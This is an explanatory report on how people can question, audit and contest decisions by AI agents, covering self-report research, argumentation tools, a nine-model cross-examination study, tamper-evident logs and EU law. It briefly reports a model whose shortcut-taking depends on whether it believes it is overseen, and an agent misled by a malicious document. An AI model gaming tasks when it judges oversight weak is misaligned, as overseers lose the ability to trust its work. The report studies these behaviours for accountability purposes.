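The researchers then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the behaviour. They counted a change as effective if the frequency of the behaviour moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it moved by 15 or less. Opus answered with and without each tool. None of the tools improved its predictions, and neither did using other predictor models or tuning the settings.

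The tools usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever said that one caused the other. The output of one tool, the natural-language autoencoder, stated the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where there was one. Such tools had done well in earlier tests on models trained to have a hidden quirk. A hidden quirk shows up as something foreign to the conversation, whereas the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually a phrase already visible in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues tested only tools that read activations, so methods that trace a model's circuits might do better.

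Models can also be trained to report on themselves. The researchers fine-tuned models on the results of these experiments, then asked them whether a given change would have altered their own behaviour. The trained models improved substantially, including on types of conversation not in their training, and did almost as well as Opus did when it read the same transcript.

But when the researchers trained a second model on the same data about the first, it predicted the first model's behaviour equally well, so the models did not seem to have inside knowledge of themselves. Li and colleagues had earlier found signs of such knowledge in planted-hint tests, so the question remains open. If Karvonen and colleagues are right, an agent's report about itself deserves about as much trust as a report from a well-informed observer.

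Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The larger of two models improved from 59% to 68% correct at identifying when a hint had decided its answer, but the smaller one did not improve. On other behaviour, the trained explanations helped weak models predict what the explaining model would do, but misled strong ones because the explanations included specific, confident claims that were often wrong. An affected person might find such an explanation more convincing than a vague one.

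Neither approach is reliable enough to settle a dispute. The experiments that the researchers used to check them are more reliable, and cost about $1 to $2 per behaviour when a strong model runs them. One experiment examined why a model had invented a file name for a tool call. The cause was a rule in the system prompt telling the model to respond with "NO other text". Without the rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. The operator who wrote it probably wanted tidy output, and might never have suspected that the rule was the cause.

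Experiments can also test more complicated explanations. *Why do models task game* finds that DeepSeek V4 Pro's decision whether to take shortcuts on a task depends on its beliefs about oversight, how capable it thinks the grader is, and whether it can earn partial credit.

### When an unfaithful account is still evidence

Nguyen and colleagues, who treat the AI system as a proxy actor, argue that even a rationale composed after the action reveals a model's priorities. This is a good reply to someone who objects to the norms a system has learned. Suppose a regulator collected 1,000 rationales from a landlord's AI agent and found that many described people on benefits as unreliable. The regulator would have reason to inspect the agent's prompt and training, even if those descriptions had not caused any refusal. Finding no such descriptions would prove much less, because a prompt can make a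 model's rationales sound principled.

Faithfulness also matters little when the objection is to the statement itself. Jake Moffatt won his case because Air Canada's chatbot had given him wrong information, and the tribunal did not need to know why the chatbot had done so.

An account can also be useful if it makes a checkable claim. If the shopping agent writes that it chose the cheapest printer available, and its log shows a cheaper one, the customer can point to the contradiction without knowing whether price was the real reason. The operator must then concede a mistake or find another explanation. An admission that the operator's instructions favoured a particular shop would be more useful, because the customer would then know to ask for the prompt. The prompt would show that the instruction existed, but not that it determined the agent's choice.

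The reply fails when the objection is about what caused the decision. If an applicant suspects that an agent marked her down for her age, its statement that it considered only her experience is almost useless as a defence, because the agent could sincerely say the same thing whether or not her age affected the mark. An operator in the European Union also takes a legal risk if it gives such a statement as its explanation, since the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires it to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. The operator could test whether age affected the mark by comparing 30 runs of the agent on her application with 30 runs on a copy that differs only in her age.

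## Can an AI system defend its own conduct when questioned?

Suppose an employer's AI agent rejects an applicant and states that it considered only her experience. She may ask how much experience the job needed, whether one more year would have been enough, and why experience should matter so much. A forum normally asks such questions before it reaches a judgement. A language model can always produce some reply, but to take a real part in the exchange, an agent would need several other abilities.

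### What an agent would need

Cranefield and Oren propose these abilities as a research agenda and have not built an agent that has them. They use an invented earthquake relief effort to show what each ability involves.

An agent must know whom it answers to and for what. The supply robot answers to the human controller, who answers to a supervisor. Cranefield and Oren describe earlier work by Baldoni and colleagues in which a written agreement names both parties, the task and the conditions under which one may demand an account from the other. An agent answers only for goals it has accepted. Such agreements suit a system with a single designer, but robots from many countries may arrive without them.

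The agent must also keep the relevant information, including what it knew at each decision, which options it considered and what happened next. Giving all of this to a controller in the middle of a rescue would not help, so the robot has to choose a short answer and add detail when asked.

The controller asks the supply robot both "why" and "what if" questions. The robot answers one "why" question by citing its rule about map age, which did not let it request a new map when its own was only two hours old. It can also work out from its rule and records that it would have requested a map if the limit had been one hour, but not if it had been three. It would need a simulation to answer the much harder question of whether a drone would have spotted the obstacle in time after such a request.

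When the robot cites its rule, it also cites a norm, but sometimes no exact rule exists, and an agent could then blame any failure on bad luck. Cranefield and Oren compare this with a city council that maintains its storm drains to handle a once-in-20-years flood. After a once-in-a-century flood, the council can defend itself by showing that this level of maintenance is normal elsewhere. A robot would need a similar standard to show that setting out with a two-hour-old map was reasonable. They leave open how to write such standards for a machine and how to keep them up to date.

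Finally, the agent must be able to change its behaviour. The day after the controller cuts the limit on map age to one hour, a drone crashes. Its battery check ignored the cold, probably because the drone came from a warm country. The controller sends all the drones a better check, although perhaps only those from warm countries needed it. Cranefield and Oren worry that such remedies will pile up, as they do in universities. Agents built on language models have a more basic difficulty, because an agent's apology and promise to do better change nothing unless the agent stores the promise in a memory that it later consults, or somebody edits the prompt or retrains the model.

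Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, had already proposed a similar goal. An agent has "justified agency" if it follows society's norms and explains its activities in terms of them. For example, a driver taking a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital runs red lights and later explains that saving a life mattered more than obeying traffic law. Langley hypothesizes that any system able to explain its decisions and follow norms could also justify itself without extra mechanisms, because it could store norms in much the same way as goals.

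Langley requires an agent to give its real reasons for an action, not plausible ones composed afterwards, and concludes that opaque policies learned from large training sets are inadequate. That would rule out most current agents. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, similarly object that agents based on language models have no explicit goals or norms that anyone could inspect. Such an agent, if asked to arrange a meeting with someone who is busy, may book one with somebody else who is free. They suggest starting with a conventional agent that has explicit goals, and letting a language model handle the details of particular steps while the agent checks the results.

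### Claims, attacks and a rule for which claims survive

Computational argumentation is one way to represent a dispute so that a program can process it. People or programs enter claims and record which claims attack which others. A fixed rule then determines which claims are accepted. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that this method suits contestation better than the usual explanations, which give a person one answer and no chance to follow up.

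In one example, a bank lends only to people in continuous employment, and its model treats any career break as an interruption. A refused applicant could object to the result, to the reasoning in her case, or to the model as a whole. If the bank tells her only that her career break counted against her, she can send evidence about the break. If it also tells her the rule, she can object that the rule penalises people who take parental leave.

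Suppose the two sides enter four claims:

- A: "We should refuse the loan, because she was not in continuous employment."
- B: "The break was parental leave, which should not count." (attacks A)
- C: "She returned six months after her leave ended, so the break was not all leave." (attacks B)
- D: "Her employer's letter shows that she returned on the day her leave ended." (attacks C)

Under one common, cautious rule, a claim survives if nothing attacks it or if surviving claims defeat everything that attacks it. Nothing attacks D, so D survives and defeats C. B then survives and defeats A, so the bank loses its reason for refusing. Without the letter, C would survive and defeat B, and the refusal would stand.

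Now suppose the bank adds claim E, that a break makes default more likely whatever the reason for it. E attacks B, and the applicant replies that B also attacks E, since a bank should not penalise parental leave even if it predicts default. Under the cautious rule, the program accepts none of A, B and E. Other rules let it accept either side's position as consistent. To choose between them, somebody has to decide whether fairness to parents outweighs the bank's interest in avoiding defaults.

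The method also works only with the claims it receives. If the employer's letter were a forgery and nobody noticed, D would still win.

According to Leofante and colleagues, a contestable system must be able to explain itself, let the person supply grounds for an objection, interact with that person, and correct what the objection exposes. In the example, correction could mean rewriting the bank's rule to make exceptions for training and parental leave. In their view, argumentation can support all four requirements, and they cite work on each, but they acknowledge that combining the pieces into a complete system will take considerable engineering.

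The bank's model in this example is a short list of rules. A neural network contains no such list, so somebody has to write one that approximates it, and the applicant may then refute a rule in the approximation without changing the network. A designer could avoid this by having a language model write the arguments and a separate program compute the decision from them. Those arguments would then determine the outcome, although the language model would still select which ones to include.

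Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer built Algocate, an interactive tool of this general kind, and presented it in 2021. It generates evidence for and against a decision, and people can contest the decision by appealing to norms. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* calls the idea sound but the tool hard to use in practice, because it needs a complete logical specification of the norms behind a decision and a ranking of arguments by strength.

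The bank would therefore have to write down everything that may count for or against a loan before the first applicant objects. If it forgot parental leave, the applicant might have no written norm to support their best argument. The bank would also have to rank fairness to parents against the risk of default, which is what the two sides disagree about. Such a tool is easier to imagine in a welfare office, where a statute already lists most of the criteria, than in a company that has never stated its own criteria. Writing the norms down might still be worthwhile, since an operator that cannot do so will struggle to justify its decisions by any other method.

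### Cross-examining nine models

Language models don't need a list of norms to start arguing. Henselmans and colleagues tested how well nine of them could defend their verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas, chosen because no option was clearly preferable. The test had four phases:

1. The model gave a verdict in its own words. The researchers separated the reasoning it wrote before the verdict from the justification it gave afterwards.
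2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the main type of argument in each text, usually from a list of 13, and adapted the standard critical questions for that type to the dilemma. The types and questions come from the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton and colleagues. For example, someone who argues from consequences should be able to say how likely those consequences are.
3. The model answered the questions, once in defence of its reasoning and once in defence of its justification.
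4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored the defence. They judged whether the claims were reasonable to believe, whether they were relevant, and whether together they gave enough reason for the conclusion. They applied these criteria to each answer and to the defence as a whole.

Two judges scoring two texts per dilemma from each of nine models, across 200 dilemmas, would give 7,200 sets of scores. The researchers lost 400 because OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's reasoning, and another 22 to refusals and formatting errors, which left 6,778. In 18.2% of these, the defence failed because it completely missed at least one criterion. The steadiness score in the table, which measures how far a model kept to its position, did not count towards failure.

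| Model | Defences that failed | Average score (0 to 1) | Steadiness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (justifications only) | 1.0% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 0.71 | 0.62 |
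| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 0.79 | 0.53 |

Llama and Claude produced about two-thirds of all the failures, and without them the failure rate would have been about 8%. Formatting explains part of Llama's result. Llama often did not follow the instruction to mark where its answer began, so the judges sometimes scored jumbled text.

Claude failed almost 13 times as often as DeepSeek but had the same average score. The judges found Claude's claims more reasonable than DeepSeek's but often thought Claude's defence as a whole did not give enough support for its verdict. Across all the models, weak defences were about as long as strong ones but contained more words such as "might" and "perhaps". The models contradicted themselves outright in only 2.1% of cases. More often, they qualified what they had said until it no longer supported the verdict.

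That could be evasion or honesty, and the researchers acknowledge that their scoring cannot distinguish the two. If the refused applicant asked a bank's agent about parental leave and it conceded that the rule should probably not apply to her, she would be delighted, but this test could have counted the same concession as a failure. The figures therefore do not reliably show which model would treat an affected person best.

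All eight models whose reasoning the researchers could score defended the reasoning they wrote before the verdict better than the justification they wrote after it. The researchers had not expected the text written for readers to score lower. They suggest that models spell out trade-offs while reasoning and leave them out of the polished version. But the gap was small, at most 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1 for any criterion across the eight models. The models also had both texts in front of them when defending their reasoning, but only the justification when defending that, and the researchers could not rule out this difference as the cause.

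The main type of argument changed between the reasoning and the justification in anywhere from 20.5% of dilemmas for Gemini to 42% for Llama. Appeals to consequences rose from about 8% of the reasoning to 16% of the justifications, so someone who read only the justifications would think the models gave more weight to consequences than their reasoning suggested. Some of these changes may be noise, since a single model did all the classifying.

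### Why a good defence doesn't prove a good decision

The test deliberately excludes whether the verdict was right, so two models could reach opposite verdicts on the same dilemma and both get full marks. That may be fair with dilemmas this ambiguous. The judges in the study also checked each defence against a written dilemma whose facts were not in dispute. Most disputes about automated decisions are different. In a dispute over a loan, for example, the two sides often disagree about the facts, and an agent working from the mistaken premise that an applicant missed two phone bills can still argue flawlessly for refusing her.

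Arguing well also comes easily to AI systems. Henselmans and colleagues cite recent research in which AI systems were more persuasive than expert human debaters, but report that in related work the same models failed to give coherent verdicts when acting as agents. A model may therefore defend whichever verdict it reaches. A regulator could check this by falsely telling the agent that it had approved the loan and asking it to defend that decision. If this defence was as good as its defence of the actual decision, neither would do much to justify the decision it supported. If the stated reasons did not produce the decision, the forum would also be questioning the wrong reasons.

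A forum learns more from a failed defence than from a successful one. If an agent contradicts itself or relies on a fact that its own file disproves, the forum has good reason to look further. Henselmans and colleagues suggest using their test this way, as a minimum that a system must meet before anyone relies on it.

Even a minimum depends on the judges. The two models agreed in 89.6% of cases on whether a defence had failed, and people settled the other 352. Because most defences passed, much of this agreement could be expected by chance. Two judges who each failed 18% of defences at random would agree about 70% of the time. The models also disagreed most where failures were common, at 29% for Claude's defences and 30% for Llama's.

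The two judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude, were also among the nine models tested. Favouritism does not seem to explain the results, since they failed Claude's defences at nearly the same rate and almost never disagreed about GPT-5.4's. But both may be biased towards confident, well-organised prose, and people reviewed only the cases where the judges differed, so an error that both made would have gone unnoticed. No affected person took part, so the study can't show whether somebody with a real grievance would have found the answers adequate.

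### Can an optimiser follow a norm?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that questioning a language model about norms is a mistake from the start, because norms cannot govern such a system, however well it talks about them. The argument is based on how the system works and does not depend on whether it is conscious.

Sarma thinks that being governed by a norm requires two abilities. The system must treat some boundaries as fixed, so that no benefit can justify crossing them. It must also be able to stop when it is about to cross one, without first calculating whether stopping is the better option. If an aircraft's instruments contradict one another in a storm, an autopilot goes on calculating the best course from meaningless readings, whereas a human pilot recognises that something is wrong and stops relying on the instruments.

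According to Sarma, the usual training of language models rules out both abilities. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to turn their preferences into a single score, and training pushes the first model towards answers that score highly. Accuracy, politeness and safety are therefore all measured on one scale, and the system will sacrifice accuracy worth 100 points for user satisfaction worth 101. A refusal is only the highest-scoring answer, which would explain why users can talk models out of refusing. Sarma concludes that accountability rests entirely with the people who design, deploy and operate the system.

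Sarma's argument is weakest where it moves from training to conduct. The score shapes the model during training, but the finished model doesn't calculate a score each time it writes a sentence. Sarma relies on the same distinction to defend human beings against one objection, arguing that evolution selected people for reproductive success but produced minds that work by their own logic and can override their impulses. Training might likewise produce a model that treats some boundaries as fixed. Sarma would answer that anything training produces is still a weighted preference, but this assumes the point in dispute.

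Sarma also accepts that no outside observation can prove that a system has the ability to stop in the required way, although failures can show that it doesn't. A court could not require such proof, because human witnesses could not provide it either. The practical warning is better founded than the proof of impossibility. Users do sometimes talk models out of their refusals, so an operator that wants a firm limit, such as a maximum payment, should have a separate program enforce it. Sarma calls such a program external management and denies that it makes the model an agent, but that distinction probably matters little to a customer whose money the program protects.

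### Who bears the consequences?

Even if Sarma is right that an AI system cannot be the accountable party, it could still give much of the explanation. Cranefield and Oren describe Jonathan Fox's distinction between soft accountability, where an institution has to answer questions, and hard accountability, where somebody can also impose sanctions or require compensation. An AI agent could answer many of the questions while its operator paid the compensation.

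The earthquake story already works roughly like this. The supervisor investigates the failed mapping drones and finds that the controller postponed their maintenance without asking a technician what effects the delay might have. The supervisor then introduces a rule requiring such consultation in future. The drones can report that they missed maintenance, but they are not at fault for missing it.

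Cranefield and Oren would go further and sanction the agents themselves. They expect a rational agent to put more effort into tasks it might have to answer for, to avoid the penalty. Sanctions could work between software agents designed to value points or access to resources, but they do very little for an affected person. The customer with the expensive printer needs a refund, and the agent has no money of its own to pay it.

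This division works only if the operator takes responsibility for what its agent tells people. If an agent told the refused applicant that parental leave had not counted against her, and the bank later said it had, she would have spent her time contesting the wrong reason. The bank could not fairly dismiss the first answer as the agent's mistake, much as Air Canada could not disown its chatbot's advice about fares.

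Somebody at the bank therefore has to be able to check the agent's answers and overrule them. Sarma warns that companies tend to raise employees' quotas because AI is fast, until employees only have time to check whether an answer looks right. A loan officer with two minutes for each complaint would then be responsible for a defence that the agent wrote and she had no time to test.

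## What records must exist before anyone objects?

A loan officer could not check an agent's answers, even with a whole day for each complaint, unless somebody had recorded what the agent did. Customers have the same problem. Suppose Ines asks a travel company's AI agent to get her from Vienna to Lisbon the day before a trade fair opens. The fair opens on Thursday 11 February, but the agent books a flight for that day instead of Wednesday. Ines notices three weeks later and objects. By then the fair's organisers have changed their website, the travel company has rewritten the agent's prompt, and the provider has replaced the model.

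### Why nobody can rebuild the evidence later

The travel company could give Ines's request to its current agent and see what it books. If the agent picks Wednesday, that reveals little about the old agent, which had a different model and prompt.

Even the old agent might not repeat its mistake, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) points out that complete access to a program and its data may not be enough to reproduce a decision if the program makes random choices or changes over time. The company could also exploit this randomness by rerunning the agent until it got a result it liked. If the old agent picked Wednesday in only 10% of runs, the company would need about ten attempts, on average, to get a run that made the agent look reliable.

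Companies also lose track of their own systems. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the complaint reaches the bank's investigators months later, they need to know which version of the model was live, which prompt it had and who approved it. Many organisations have this information scattered across configuration files, engineering tools and email threads, and some never recorded it.

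### What to record

A usable record of an agent's action contains:

- the user's instruction, in her own words
- the operator's prompt and settings, with their version number
- the version of the model and of the software around it
- copies of the web pages, emails and documents that the agent retrieved
- each request the agent sent to a tool, and what came back
- any approval, including what the person saw when she gave it
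- the identity under which the agent acted, and for whom

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026, *Agent Flight Recorder*) built a system that records much of this. For each action, it stores what the model proposed separately from the command that ran, so an investigator can see whether the command changed before it ran. It also stores the effects, any safety checks and approvals, the sources the agent used, the software versions, and which other agent, if any, delegated the task. But none of its eight fields explicitly covers the user's instruction or the operator's prompt, and Ines's case depends on both. Ojewale and colleagues propose keeping prompts under version control, which records the date and author of every change.

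Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's written reasoning because it differs between models, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and providers may forbid customers to log it. Leaving it out loses less information than it might seem to, because such reasoning often doesn't include what caused an action.

Labelled fields also make a log easier to search. The researchers simulated an incident in which a malicious document misled an agent, and then looked for the safety check that had evaluated the harmful action. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 entries, only one of which was relevant. A search of the labelled fields returned only that entry. The researchers planted the incident and wrote the searches themselves, so an investigator with a good commercial tool would probably gain less from the labels.

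The last item on the list, identity, is harder to record than it looks. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. An ordinary login token cannot connect what one agent does at different companies, or connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it, according to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposed giving each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also calls for identifiers that distinguish otherwise identical agents. If the travel company runs 5,000 copies of its agent, an airline record that names only the company would not let Ines find her own session. Identifiers can also be stolen, so a log may show whose credentials were used for a booking but not who used them.

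### Four ways to book the wrong day

At least four faults could have produced Ines's Thursday ticket. The agent may have misread "the day before". The fair's web page may have given the wrong opening day. The flight search tool may have listed a Thursday flight as a Wednesday one. Or the company may have set its agent to accept a flight one day later if that flight saved at least €50.

| Log entry | Misread instruction | Misleading web page | Faulty tool | Operator's default |
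|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening day on the saved web page | Thursday | Friday | Thursday | Thursday |
| Setting that allows later, cheaper flights | Off | Off | Off | On |
| Day in the agent's search request | Thursday | Thursday | Wednesday | Wednesday and Thursday |
| Day the tool gave for the chosen flight | Thursday | Thursday | Wednesday | Thursday |
| Day on the ticket | Thursday | Thursday | Thursday | Thursday |

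Without the saved web page, nobody could tell whether the agent misread the instruction or the page was misleading. The company's settings show that the agent searched for a day Ines had not asked for because of the operator's default. Without them, the search would look like the agent's mistake.

Suppose the log matches the last column. The tool offered a Wednesday flight for €212 and a Thursday flight for €148, and the setting was on. This strongly suggests that the setting caused the agent's choice, but Ojewale and colleagues caution that an audit trail shows the order of events and doesn't show that one caused another. The company could test the setting by running the agent on the saved request, web page and search results, 30 times with the setting on and 30 times with it off. If the agent chose Thursday 27 times with the setting on and once with it off, the setting almost certainly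 made the difference. The company can run this test only if the provider still offers the old model.

The log has to include the screen on which Ines confirmed the purchase, as well as her click. If the screen gave the date, the company will reply that she agreed to Thursday. If it gave only the route and the price, her click is weak evidence that she agreed to that day.

Ines now has her explanation. She still objects that the company shouldn't trade a day of her time for €64 without asking her, and the company can't answer that objection with any log entry.

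### Making a log hard to rewrite

The company that holds the log may lose money because of it. Kroll and colleagues note that logs are ordinary files, which someone can rewrite to describe events that never happened. An append-only log, which lets a program add entries but not change or delete them, helps only if the company can't switch off that restriction.

Cryptography offers a way to make changes visible. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data, and almost any change to the data produces a different hash. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it:

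prevᵢ = H(eᵢ₋₁)

where eᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry and H computes the hash. If an employee changes the setting in entry 4 from "on" to "off", the hash stored in entry 5 no longer matches.

However, the company could recompute every later hash and produce a false log with no visible break. To rule this out, it has to give a hash to an outsider before the dispute begins. Bindschaedler and colleagues group entries into batches and repeatedly hash pairs of hashes together until one remains, a structure called a Merkle tree. They then chain the batches:

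Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Here Mₜ is the final hash of batch t, and ‖ means joining the two values end to end. The company publishes only Rₜ, which is 32 bytes long and reveals nothing about the entries. Later, the company can prove that an entry belonged to a batch of 100, without showing the other 99, by supplying the entry's record, seven hashes from the tree and the previous batch's published value.

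The researchers tampered with simulated logs of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone exposed edits at nine of the ten positions they tried, missing only the final entry. Adding the Merkle tree exposed the edit to the final entry too. Neither the chain nor the tree exposed an alternative log that was consistent throughout, which is what a dishonest company would create. Comparing the log with the published hashes exposed all ten alternative logs.

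This protection needs little time or storage, and it can be cheap. The full system took about 48 microseconds per event and stored 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain log. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-cost network built on the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If Ines's booking took 12 events, publishing their hashes on the low-cost network would cost about three-hundredths of a cent. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that another hash-chained log recorded about 44,600 events per second on one processor core. That was 93 times slower than adding entries to an unprotected list, but each event still took much less time than a single call to a model, which typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Storing the web pages probably costs more, but these figures do not cover it.

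Bindschaedler and colleagues think a public blockchain is worth its cost mainly when the two sides have not agreed in advance on a third party to trust. Otherwise an independent timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler. The company could also email Ines the latest hash with her ticket, so that she could prove it if the company later replaced that part of the log.

### Proving that a rule was followed without revealing it

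A bank may be willing to prove that it followed its scoring rule but unwilling to publish the rule. Kroll and colleagues propose two tools for such cases.

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. In January, the bank publishes a short code computed from its rule. Nobody can work out the rule from the code, and the bank cannot later find another rule that fits it. If an applicant sues in June, the bank gives the court the rule and a key, and the court can check that the bank has not swapped a discriminatory rule for a neutral one. If the bank can't or won't produce them, the court knows that it has misbehaved but not how. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the court could then assume the worst.

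A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The bank makes separate commitments to its rule f, the applicant's data x and the decision z, and then proves that

f(x) = z

The public can verify that this rule and these data produce this decision without seeing any of the three. The bank can also prove some facts about the rule, such as that an applicant's score would have been the same if her gender had been different. Such proof would answer an applicant who suspected the bank of using a harsher rule for her than for everyone else. She would still need to see the income figure in her file to check that it was right.

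If the rule involves random choices, the program can derive them all from one recorded number, called a seed, so that an investigator can repeat the decision exactly. The seed should come from a source the bank doesn't control, such as a public draw. Otherwise the bank could try many seeds and keep the one that produced the result it wanted.

These protocols can have faults. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) examined a version of this proposal and reported that any applicant could have falsely accused the authority of misconduct. The researchers added digital signatures to prevent this. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can be inefficient for some applications. The methods suit a fixed formula better than a large language model, but the travel company could still use them to prove that a separate program had enforced Ines's price limit.

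### Correct records of a bad rule

Kroll and colleagues warn that proving a program matches its specification does not show that the specification is lawful or good policy. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, distinguishes whether a system follows its rules from whether those rules are right. Svea Ekonomi, for example, could have proved that it gave every Finnish speaker the same reduced number of points. In reply to Kroll and colleagues, Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, argues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discrimination, because its causes are often in society rather than in the code.

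The failure of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which Kroll describes, shows how a bad design decision can go unnoticed despite everyone's checks. Software needed only on the ground kept running after lift-off, as its designers had intended, and crashed when a number became too large for it. The backup, running the same software, had already crashed. An untampered log would have recorded the crash accurately, but somebody still had to ask why the designers had left the software running.

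A log can also be incomplete or false. Bindschaedler and colleagues guarantee only that nobody has altered the events their recorder received. If the travel agent contacts the airline by a route that bypasses the recorder, the log may show no gap. If the company writes a false entry, the hash chain will protect it. The researchers suggest secure hardware that could show outsiders that an unmodified recorder was running, but they have not built it.

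*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because they can miss breakdowns in delegation and oversight. For example, a log might show that a loan officer approved a refusal, but not that she thought a colleague had already checked the file.

### The conflict with privacy

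Ines's log contains her travel plans and perhaps her passport number. If the agent searched her inbox for the name of the fair, the log also contains other people's emails. Data protection law requires the company to keep only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs it, but the company cannot know in January which entry Ines will need in February.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each entry with a separate key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive the keys to those three entries and read nothing else. But the system derives those keys from a key for the whole batch, so anyone who obtains the batch key, for instance through a court order, can read every entry in the batch.

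The same design makes deletion difficult. To erase Ines's data, the company has to destroy or replace the batch key, because it could otherwise use that key to derive the keys to her entries again. Other customers' entries also depend on the batch key. Even after it is gone, the hashes and some details, such as times and tool names, remain in the log. The researchers leave open whether this would count as erasure under the GDPR.

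Ojewale and colleagues suggest keeping hashes and redacted summaries in the main log and the full text in a separate store that fewer people can open. But this helps Ines only if the company keeps the full text, because a summary such as "customer requested flight to Lisbon" would leave out the three words she needs, "the day before". Attackers could also use identifiers to single out particular agents and their users.

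### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The text in Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-keeping* lists three purposes for the logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and helping the operator monitor its use. The list does not include helping an affected person contest a decision. *Record keeping*, a guide for engineers, notes that the act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

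Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs they control, and Article 26(6) requires operators to keep theirs for at least six months, according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*. An amendment in July 2026 postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26 until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also allows the Commission to limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 for AI in some of those products, where other EU law protects people at least as well.

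Six months is short, given that the Finnish ombudsman alone spent more than a year investigating Svea Ekonomi. Stewart would make operators keep logs for three years. Since six months is only a minimum, a careful operator would stop deleting a person's records as soon as she objected. None of this would help Ines, because Annex III does not list flight bookings.

### Withholding evidence in court

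The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, gives companies a stronger reason to keep records. It treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 8 December 2026. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026.

Ines cannot use the directive to recover the price of her ticket, because it does not cover purely financial losses such as a wrong fare or a refused loan. She would have to rely on contract or consumer law, which the directive leaves in place. The directive covers death and injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use for their work. If the agent had deleted her family photographs while filing her ticket, she could claim compensation from the manufacturer. That would usually be the provider, or the travel company if it had put its own name on the agent.

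Under Article 9, once Ines had presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court would have to order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it had. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which matters for a log of 10,000 events. The manufacturer can ask for evidence too, such as Ines's messages to the agent.

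Normally Ines would have to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Article 10 makes this easier in several situations:

- If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
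- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and Ines shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court presumes what she could not prove.

The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions, and a good log may be the best way to do it.

However, Article 9 covers only evidence the manufacturer has. A company that never kept a log has nothing to withhold, so the first presumption might not apply. Ines could instead rely on the presumption about technical complexity, which the company would struggle to rebut without records.

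Similarly, under the US federal rules that Kroll and colleagues cite, a court may presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable to a party if that party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it and intended to deprive the other side of it. A company that routinely deletes its logs every six months, before anyone has complained, would probably avoid that presumption.

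## Do people who contest automated decisions get them corrected?

A perfect log of Ines's booking would not have helped her if she hadn't complained, and most people don't complain. The best figures on who complains and how often they succeed come from social media in the European Union and health insurance in the United States. These figures do not separate automated decisions from human ones, although software makes most moderation decisions and some American insurers use AI to review requests for treatment.

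### Complaints about social media

Under the Digital Services Act, users can complain to the platform itself. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users have appealed 165 million decisions this way and platforms reversed 30% of them.

Appeals are still rare compared with the number of decisions. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected 630 million records of moderation decisions by the eight largest social media platforms in the second half of 2025. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, the blogger Maynard counted 45 million decided complaints for the same months across very large platforms of every kind, 39% of which led to at least a partial reversal. By these figures, users complained about fewer than one decision in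 ten. The comparison is rough because the two counts cover different services and Trujillo and colleagues found inconsistent or incomplete reporting at all eight platforms.

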